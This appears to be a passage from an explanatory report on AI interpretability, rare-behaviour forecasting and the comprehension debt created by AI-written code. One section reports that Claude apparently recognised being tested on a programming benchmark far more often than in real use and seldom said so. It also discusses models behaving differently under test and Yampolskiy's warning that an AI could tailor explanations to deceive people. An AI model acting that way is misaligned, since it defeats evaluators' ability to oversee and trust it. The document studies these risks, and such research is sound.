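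In July, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) presented a different tool, the *Jacobian lens*, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They used it to find the concepts that a model is ready to put into words. The lens measures how much a pattern of activations affects the model's later output, averaged over many contexts (*Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?*, 2026). The researchers compare these concepts to the small part of a person's mental activity that the person can describe and deliberately reason with. When the concept "France" is active, for example, the model can use it to recall the country's capital, currency or continent. When the researchers blocked these representations, the model still conversed normally but lost much of its ability to reason. *J-Space* reproduces a small example on a model that anyone can download.

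If a model's deliberate reasoning passes through a small set of readable concepts, inspectors have far less to examine. But most of what the model does, including using correct grammar and recalling simple facts, doesn't pass through those concepts. The model could also have a harmful habit that needs no deliberate reasoning.

### Grading an explanation by the proof it allows

Researchers can find an explanation of a network convincing even when it is incomplete or wrong, so a test that doesn't depend on their judgement would help. Gross and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, proposed using the explanation to prove a guarantee about the network's performance. A good explanation should make the proof short, the guarantee strong, or both.

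Researchers studied very small transformers that had learned to pick the largest number from a list. Four numbers from 0 to 63 can form about 16.8 million lists, and a computer can prove exactly how often a network is right by running it on all of them. This requires no understanding of the network, but a shorter proof has to use some fact about how it works. These networks give most weight to the largest number in the list and then copy it, so a proof can check how the network weighs the two numbers in each of only 4,096 pairs. The proof then has to assume the worst about everything this explanation leaves out, so it guarantees a lower accuracy than the network achieves.

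Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies on 151 networks. The shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding, and explanations closer to what the network does gave better guarantees. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) notes that the method can grade explanations regardless of how researchers arrived at them.

This is the same advantage that the sum of the discounts has over the table of fees, and the amount of computation measures how much work the understanding saves. The main obstacle is small irregularities that no explanation accounts for. Suppose a hundred leftover effects can each raise or lower an output by 1. If their directions are random, the total will usually be between −20 and 20, but a proof has to cover every total from −100 to 100. In a larger network, this range can become so wide that the guarantee is worthless. Gross and colleagues suggest that researchers may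 have to settle for statements about what typically happens.

The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit organisation in California, works on estimates of that kind. It asks whether an explanation can predict a network's accuracy at least as well as running the network on random examples, using the same amount of computation. In January 2026 it published AlgZoo, a collection of networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters, trained on simple tasks such as finding the position of the second-largest number in a list. The largest network its researchers believed they more or less fully understood had 32 parameters. They had also worked hard to understand one with 432 parameters, but had not succeeded.

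Their standard is much stricter than the one in Lindsey's study, so both groups can be right about networks of such different sizes. A researcher can learn how Claude names the capital of Texas and still not be able to predict how often the model will be wrong.

### Forecasting behaviour too rare to observe

Developers who can't explain a model can still estimate how often it misbehaves. If they test it on N randomly chosen prompts and every answer is harmless, they can be about 95% confident that its failure rate is below 3/N. For 3,000 prompts, that limit is one failure in 1,000, which could still mean up to a million failures for a company that expects a billion prompts.

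A language model chooses its words partly at random, so the same prompt can lead to either a harmless or a harmful answer. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones and colleagues (2025) get more information from each prompt by estimating the probability that it leads to the unwanted behaviour, even if that probability is far too small for the behaviour to appear in a test. When the behaviour is writing a particular sentence, they can calculate its probability directly, because the model assigns a probability to every possible next token.

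They then look at the prompts with the highest probabilities and extend the trend. Suppose the riskiest of 100 prompts has a one-in-10¹² chance of producing the behaviour, and the riskiest of 10,000 has a one-in-10⁶ chance. The exponent halved as the number of prompts grew a hundredfold. If that continues, the riskiest of a million prompts will have a one-in-1,000 chance, and the riskiest of 100 million about a 3 percent chance. A developer could forecast this after testing only 10,000 prompts.

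Jones and colleagues found that real models followed this kind of trend closely enough to predict behaviour for up to 1,000 times as many prompts as the researchers had tested. The behaviours included giving instructions for making dangerous chemicals. The forecast relies on the test prompts resembling those users will send, and on the trend continuing beyond the prompts tested. The first condition fails when someone deliberately searches for a harmful prompt. Jones and colleagues suggest repeating the forecast while people are using the model, because the developer would then have real prompts to work from.

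Another condition is that the model behaves the same way in tests as it does elsewhere, which Volkswagen's cars did not. Anthropic used natural language autoencoders, which translate a model's activations into text, to look for signs that Claude had recognised a test. According to *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, the translations indicated this for 26 percent of problems in a standard programming test, but for under 1 percent of real conversations. Claude seldom mentioned in its answers that it had recognised a test.

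A model that recognises a test may not behave differently in it, and the translations can be mistaken. Even if the model behaved perfectly whenever it recognised a test, recognising 26 percent of them would weaken the evidence only to a limited extent, provided that the other tests were typical of real use. Out of 3,000 successes, about 2,220 would still count, and the upper limit on the failure rate would rise from one in 1,000 to about one in 740. But developers usually test for dangerous behaviour with invented situations, which may be easier to recognise than a programming problem. If a model recognised all of them, passing any number of these tests would provide no evidence about what it does when it believes the situation is real.

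### Yampolskiy's argument that nobody could understand an advanced AI

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy thinks the problem has no complete solution. In *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), he argued that an advanced AI could not accurately explain some of its decisions, and that people could not understand some of the accurate explanations it did give. He accepts that people can understand simple systems built for a narrow task, such as playing noughts and crosses.

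He illustrates the first claim with a network that decides on mortgages using 100 facts about each applicant. A full explanation would list all 100 facts and every parameter, which would be a copy of the network. An explanation with only the two most important facts would be inaccurate, because the other 98 also affected the decision. He supports this with a result about compression. No method can shorten every possible sequence of data without losing information, so some decisions must have no explanation shorter than the system itself.

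The result is correct, but it applies to all possible sequences. Most possible tables of behaviour have no short description, and the ones that programs produce are exceptions. A trained network is already a far shorter description than the list of its answers to 10⁵⁰ prompts. Researchers have to investigate case by case whether a given network has a still shorter description. In AlgZoo they have struggled to find one for a network of 432 parameters, and this difficulty supports Yampolskiy's pessimism more than the compression argument does.

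Yampolskiy's definition of an explanation is also stricter than most people need. He requires it to be "100% accurate" and treats any omission as a loss of accuracy. But a statement can omit nearly everything and still be exactly true. "The network never approves anyone with an income below 10,000 euros" mentions one fact out of 100, and a tool like those in the competition might prove it for a small network. Barez and colleagues distinguish between researchers who hope for a complete account of how a network works and others who want enough insight to carry out a specific safety task. Yampolskiy's argument, if it succeeds, shows only that the first group's goal is out of reach.

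He also uses Gödel's theorem, which implies that some true mathematical statements have no proof in a given system of axioms. He reasons that if decisions are like mathematical statements and explanations are like proofs, some decisions have no explanation. This is the weakest part of his case, because a network reaches each decision through a finite calculation that anyone with enough time could repeat. He also concedes that his comparison may not preserve what the decisions mean.

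Yampolskiy's second claim, about people's limits, is stronger. He points out that people can hold only about seven items in short-term memory, and that some concepts may require more intelligence than anyone has. In the island version of noughts and crosses, people played worse when given a correct explanation that was too long. AI has already produced a correct proof of the Riemann hypothesis that nobody has been able to explain, though mathematicians may still manage it, as they have with other difficult proofs. An AI might help by finding simpler explanations, but Yampolskiy warns that a system that can adapt explanations to a person's limits could also use them to deceive that person. People would need a way to check the explanation without relying on the system that wrote it.

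## What happens when AI writes code faster than people can read it

A program that an AI model writes is easier to inspect than the model itself. People can read the program's lines, names and branches, and they can test it, divide it into parts or prove things about it, as with any other program. But someone has to find the time to do this. People who typed their own code usually had to think about each line at least once, while an AI model can produce a thousand lines that nobody has thought about.

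### How many seconds each line gets

Anthropic gave figures for this change in its prospectus, the document a company files before selling shares to the public. *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (Montoro, 2026) reports that Claude wrote over 90 percent of the contributions to the company's code in September 2026. The share was over 80 percent in May, according to *Anthropic admite* (iMasters, 2026), and below 10 percent when Anthropic launched its programming tool Claude Code in February 2025. *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (Europa Press, 2026) reports that engineers contributed, on average, more than 45 times as much code per day from July to September 2026 as in 2024.

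Suppose an engineer added 100 lines of code a day in 2024, and a colleague spent two hours reviewing them, or 72 seconds per line. At 45 times the volume, the colleague would have 4,500 lines to review, and two hours would allow 1.6 seconds per line. A reviewer who did nothing else for eight hours could spend 6.4 seconds per line. Reviewing as carefully as before would take 90 hours for each day's code. The starting figures are invented, but with any others, the time per line would still fall by a factor of 45 if the total review time stayed the same.

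This accounts only for reading each line once. If there are 45 times as many new features, about 2,000 times as many pairs of them might conflict.

The volume of code probably overstates the problem, though. Montoro points out that the prospectus doesn't define a contribution, and the two figures are hard to reconcile, possibly because they count different things. If people typed the remaining 10 percent themselves, each engineer would be writing up to 4.5 times as much by hand as they contributed in total in 2024. If they typed only as much as in 2024, Claude's share would be about 98 percent rather than 90.

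Some of the new code also matters less. METR (2026), a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but the median estimates of how much more valuable their work had become ranged from 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question. METR explains that people take on tasks they would otherwise have skipped, such as building an interactive display of their data, because AI has made them easy. Nobody needs to understand a script that someone runs once and deletes. But even if only one new line in ten deserved a careful reading, Anthropic's reviewers would have 4.5 times as much to read as in 2024.

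The change extends beyond AI companies. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) describes a dataset of almost a million *pull requests*, proposed changes that a project's members can review before accepting. AI agents submitted them across more than 100,000 projects in under a year.

### Comprehension debt and related terms

Programmers have long used the term *technical debt* for shortcuts in code that make later changes harder. *Comprehension debt* extends the metaphor to what a team doesn't understand about code it already depends on.

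*From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt* (Storey, 2026) describes a student team that built a product quickly with AI and got stuck in the eighth week, when simple changes kept breaking other parts. The students blamed messy code, but none of them could explain why they had made certain design decisions or how the parts were supposed to work together.

Storey distinguishes *cognitive debt*, the gradual loss of a team's shared understanding, from *intent debt*, the lack of a written record of a program's goals, limits and reasons. If nobody at the pool has noticed the negative fee, the team has cognitive debt, which it can reduce by studying the code. If nobody recorded whether the manager intended that fee, the team also has intent debt, and studying the code won't reveal what the manager intended. Storey thinks AI may reduce technical debt by tidying up code while increasing cognitive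 and intent debt.

In *Epistemological Debt*, Ginac (2026) uses the title phrase to mean the share of a system's behaviour that none of its maintainers can currently explain. His main addition is to distinguish people who never learned how the code works from people whose knowledge is out of date. A newcomer who pastes error messages into an AI tool and accepts its repairs belongs to the first group.

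Ginac illustrates the second with an imaginary engineer who built part of a payment service. When a payment fails, the service tries again, using an identifying key to recognise the second attempt as the same payment. Over six months the engineer reviews and approves a series of AI-written changes, all of which pass their tests. One of them moves the place where the service creates the key, so every attempt gets a new one and customers start paying twice. Because the engineer knows the old program perfectly, she goes straight to the check that should prevent this, but the check is working as designed and the fault is in where the key is created.

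Reviewing the changes didn't keep the engineer's knowledge current, because approving a change takes much less thought than working it out. To tell outdated knowledge from carelessness, Ginac suggests asking the engineer to check again, which will improve the review only if she was careless.

One weakness of his definition is that a share of behaviour is hard to measure usefully. Someone who has never noticed the pool's negative fee can explain seven of the program's eight behaviours, or 87.5 percent, but not the one that matters. A large program has so many behaviours that a percentage would mean very little. Ginac's prediction is more practical. He expects organisations that rely heavily on AI to take longer to diagnose unfamiliar failures than similar organisations that don't. Companies could record those times, but nobody has run the study.

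The debt metaphor can also mislead. A borrower has to repay a loan, but a team that deletes a program before it fails or needs changing faces no consequences for having misunderstood it.

### What people learn when AI helps

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested whether programmers learn less when AI helps them. They recruited 52 people who used Python regularly, more than half of whom had been coding for at least seven years. None had used Trio, a Python library for running several tasks at once. Everyone had up to 35 minutes to complete two coding tasks with Trio as quickly as possible, and half could ask an AI assistant that could write the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

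The people with AI scored an average of 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz (p = 0.010), which Shen and Tamkin describe as a 17 percent difference. They weren't significantly faster, although all of them finished both tasks and four of the 26 people without AI did not. The gap in quiz scores was widest on questions about finding errors. People without AI had run into more errors during the tasks and had to solve them on their own.

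Shen and Tamkin then watched the screen recordings and sorted most of the AI users into six groups:

| How people used the AI | People | Average time in minutes | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Got code from it, then asked questions about the code | 2 | 24 | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 | 65% |
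| Let it write everything | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Started with questions, then let it write everything | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Repeatedly asked it to find or check errors | 4 | 31 | 24% |

The people in the first and fourth rows got their code in the same way, but those in the first row then asked questions about it. They took about five minutes longer and scored more than twice as high. However, the groups are tiny and people chose their own approach, so those who asked questions may already have been more curious or more able.

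Goedecke, in *How does AI impact skill formation?*, questions whether the experiment proves that AI makes people "slower and dumber", as some readers concluded. The experiment doesn't show that they became slower. It also tested what people knew about one library minutes after they had hurried through two exercises, and a programmer with months to learn a system might use AI differently. On the other hand, the participants used a chatbot, and Shen and Tamkin expect the loss in learning to be larger with agents, which people need to ask fewer questions.

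A much larger study, *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026), followed 10,419 users of the programming contest site Codeforces from 2018 to 2025. A pattern of practice that the study connects with AI use was associated with slower improvement among ordinary users, but not among those linked to the teams for two elite contests. This is only a correlation, but it is consistent with the idea that the way people use AI matters. As the study points out, one person can use AI to replace practice and another to support it, and both can hand in the same program.

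### Faster, slower and unable to tell

People are also poor judges of how AI affects their work. In early 2025, Joel Becker and colleagues at METR randomly allowed or forbade AI for each task that 16 experienced developers did on their own open-source projects. Tasks took 19 percent longer with AI, but the developers thought it had made them roughly a fifth faster.

The slowdown is now mainly of historical interest. METR (2026) began a second experiment in August 2025 with ten of the same developers and 47 new ones, who completed more than 800 tasks. With AI, the original developers took an estimated 18 percent less time and the new ones 4 percent less, though both estimates are uncertain enough that there may have been no benefit. The true benefit was probably larger. Many developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and 30 to 50 percent of participants held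 back some tasks for the same reason. One said he avoided submitting work that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it.

These experiments measured speed rather than understanding, but developers who misjudge something as simple as how long a task took may also misjudge how well they understand the result. Storey cites research by Shaw and Nave, which found that people who accept an AI's output with little scrutiny become more confident even when that output is wrong.

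### Whether AI-written code is harder to change

Teams that lack time to read AI-written code would have a second problem if that code were also unusually confusing. *Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on this with 151 people, nearly all professional developers. Some added a feature to a web application, with or without an AI assistant. New participants then developed those versions further without AI. They took about as long whether or not AI had helped write the code, and the quality of their work was about the same.

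This is good evidence that code written with an assistant can be as easy to work on as other code. It provides little evidence about comprehension debt, because everyone in the second stage was new to the code. In a normal team, the author of a feature often maintains it later, and the experiment couldn't show whether authors who had used AI knew their own code less well. *Theory of Developer Momentum* (Starr, Mann and Storey, 2026) cites an earlier laboratory study that provides limited evidence on this question. All 12 developers who tried to repair code from GitHub's assistant Copilot found it harder than repairing code they had written themselves.

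AI agents seem to have more trouble with code by other agents than with human code. Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, took 1,377 real programming tasks and removed some of the existing code that each task built on. An agent rewrote the missing code, and the researchers kept only versions that passed the project's existing tests. Then an agent attempted each task twice, once on the human code and once on the agent's replacement.

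Agents did worse on the agent-written replacement than on the human version in 12 of the study's 16 comparisons. In the largest drop, one model's success rate fell from 45.2 to 32.0 percent. In 454 cases an agent succeeded on only one of the two versions, and 64 percent of those successes were on the human version. The tasks and their tests came from the human projects, which may have favoured the human versions, and newer models have since overtaken the four in the study.

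Standard measures of code, including McCabe's cyclomatic complexity, mostly failed to explain the difference. Small changes in how the code handled errors and unexpected inputs explained more of it. For example, suppose one version of the pool's program stops with an error if it doesn't recognise a membership number, and another treats the visitor as a non-member. Both pass every test that uses valid numbers. A later feature that relies on the error to catch forged cards will work only with the first version. A reviewer who has 1.6 seconds per line is unlikely to notice such a difference.

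Which agent a team uses may matter more than whether it uses one. *Not All Agents Are Equal* compared agents' changes with people's in real projects. It found that on several measures, the quality of code and the maintenance it needed differed more between agents than between agents and people.

Reports from companies and open-source projects suggest that the work has moved to reviewing and fixing code. *AI-assisted programming may decrease the productivity of experienced developers* found that productivity in open-source projects rose after Copilot appeared, but it raises the concern that experienced members have to review and rework more code from less experienced ones. InfoQ's *Survey Finds AI-Generated Code Increases Debugging and Failure Rates* (2026) describes a survey by the research firm Coleman Parkes, which found that the main bottleneck had shifted from writing code to debugging,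 understanding and maintaining it. Undo, which sells tools for finding the causes of software failures, commissioned the survey and so had an interest in that result.

### The case that little has been lost

Nobody has ever understood a large program line by line. Storey accepts this and cites case studies from the 1980s in which no developer understood a whole system. Programmers have also long used libraries they didn't fully understand and copied solutions from websites without knowing how they worked. Hardly anyone reads the machine code a compiler produces, and few people see this as a serious problem.

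Supporters of AI programming can also argue that a team that wrote none of its code but has a good AI model to read it might understand the code better than the original programmers did, if understanding a program means being able to answer questions about it correctly. People forget what they wrote, and they change jobs. An AI model can reread a program whenever someone has a question, follow a value through hundreds of files and write a test to check its own answer. AI models have already found faults that human readers missed for decades.

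The argument that programmers no longer need to know every line is strong, but the comparison with compilers is its weakest part. A Python program already determines the fee for every visitor to the pool, so compiling it involves no choices about fees. A request in English leaves many choices open. "Write a fee calculator with discounts for children, members and evening visitors" fits a program that adds the discounts together, where the lowest fee is −1 euro, and one that applies only the largest discount, where the lowest fee is 6 euros. Someone who knows only the request can't tell which program they have.

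When teams of specialists wrote a program, no single person knew all of it, but someone had usually thought about each part. Ginac worries that nobody may ever have thought about some parts of an AI-written program, so the team would never have had a theory, in Naur's sense, of those parts.

This may not matter if an AI reader can supply what the missing person would have known. So the argument depends largely on how often AI answers questions about code correctly.

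### How accurate AI is as a reader

Early results were poor. *RubberDuckBench* (2026) asked models from 2025 questions about code, and on average 58.3 percent of their answers contained made-up information about the project or its libraries. OpenAI's o3, one of the best performers overall, made things up in 10 of its 15 answers.

AI did much better in *On the Viability of Requirements Generation From Code* (2026). A language model read the code of two projects and listed what the code did. People who checked the list judged seven of its 114 statements (6.1 percent) false. That included one of the 56 statements about Mattermost, a mature program with many contributors, and six of the 58 about a student project. AI may find well-organised code easier to describe, as people do, but the checkers may also have missed some errors in the more complex program.

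Because an explanation usually contains many statements, even an error rate of 6.1 percent per statement can leave most explanations with at least one error. If each statement has that chance of being false, independently of the others, an explanation with 20 statements is completely correct only 28 percent of the time. The figure would be about 70 percent at Mattermost's error rate and 11 percent at the student project's.

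An explanation can also mislead without containing a false statement. An AI could correctly describe all three of the pool's discounts without mentioning that together they exceed the price. Counting false statements would miss this omission. *RepoProbe* (2026) comes closer to catching such omissions by using checklists of what a good answer should include. It tested 20 AI systems on questions about whole codebases, and even the best gave complete answers only moderately often. The systems wrote fluently but had difficulty tracing connections between files and supporting their answers with evidence from the code.

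Sometimes an AI doesn't read the relevant code at all. *Agent Retrieval Bench* (2026) gave agents 287 tasks that required finding particular files, and the agents never opened any of the right files in 27 to 35 percent of them. This is a serious weakness for questions about every run of a program, because one unread line can change the answer.

Accuracy also depends on the kind of question. In *SWE-QA-Pro* (2026), AI models were consistently good at finding where something happens in a program, and weaker at explaining why its designers chose one approach over another. Some of those reasons may not be in the code, a problem Storey calls intent debt.

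*Between the Commits* (2026) examined about 3,900 parts of an AI's answers during work on a codebase written entirely by AI. The AI was noticeably less accurate when it proposed repairs than when it stated facts, explained how something worked or diagnosed a fault. Two language models did the grading, and a human researcher with access to the project's records checked 400 of their verdicts. The researcher agreed with 98.2 percent of the verdicts about simple facts and 93.3 percent of those about repairs. One AI can therefore do much of the checking of another's statements, at least when it has good records to compare them with.

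An AI that reads code is most useful when it supports its answer with evidence that doesn't depend on trusting the AI, such as a failing test or a proof that a separate program can check, rather than with an explanation alone.

### What a person still has to know

If AI writes the code, explains it and checks it, people might need to know only what they want. The pool's manager would state that no fee may fall below zero and leave the rest to machines. Tests and proofs already make this possible for some properties, but the manager still has to think of the requirement, and many people think of requirements only when they see how the program works. If one model does all three jobs, it may repeat the same mistake in each. A model that misreads "members pay 4 euros less" as "members pay 4 euros" could write a program that charges members 4 euros, a test that checks for that fee and an explanation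 that clearly describes it.

Storey thinks teams should not only state requirements but also treat shared understanding as something they have to deliver, like working code. They would record the reasons for decisions when they make them, and hold sessions in which developers explain code they didn't write. She warns against letting AI produce documents that give only the appearance of understanding. Recording reasons would reduce intent debt with little effort, since a sentence about why a discount exists takes a minute to write. The explanation sessions are harder to fit in when each engineer adds 4,500 lines a day.

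Ginac wants newcomers to solve problems without AI before they are allowed to delegate them, and experienced engineers to work out the most consequential changes themselves. Storey suggests asking an agent to rebuild a feature with different tests or a different design. This now takes little effort and may help a team relearn how the feature works. Ginac thinks regenerating code makes matters worse, because the team gets a new program without doing the thinking that would have taught them about it. The results in Shen and Tamkin's table suggest that both could be right, since rebuilding might help people who question the new version but not those who just accept it. Neither Ginac nor Storey has tested these proposals.

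Shen and Tamkin focus on a different kind of knowledge, the general skill needed to supervise AI. Finding errors is a large part of that job, and that skill suffered most in their experiment. A company could therefore come to depend on reviewers who learned to program before AI did most of the work, and have trouble replacing them.

Anthropic does not expect that Claude can safely be left to build successive generations of AI models entirely on its own, without meaningful human oversight or understanding, according to a statement quoted by Europa Press. The statement does not specify how much people would have to understand. Anthropic also warned that its measurements arrive late, so it might recognise a sharp acceleration in its own development only after it had happened.

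At that pace, reviewers can't realistically read everything. A reviewer who spent 72 seconds on each line could cover 100 of the day's 4,500 lines, or 2.2 percent. That makes Ginac's proposal to concentrate on consequential changes the most practical of these, but someone has to identify those changes. At the pool, a reviewer must check a change to the payment code promptly but can put off a change to the colour of a button, provided that the program's structure keeps the button from affecting payments. In Ginac's example, the change that made customers pay twice only moved where the program created a key. A reviewer choosing which 2 percent to read could easily have mistaken it for harmless tidying.
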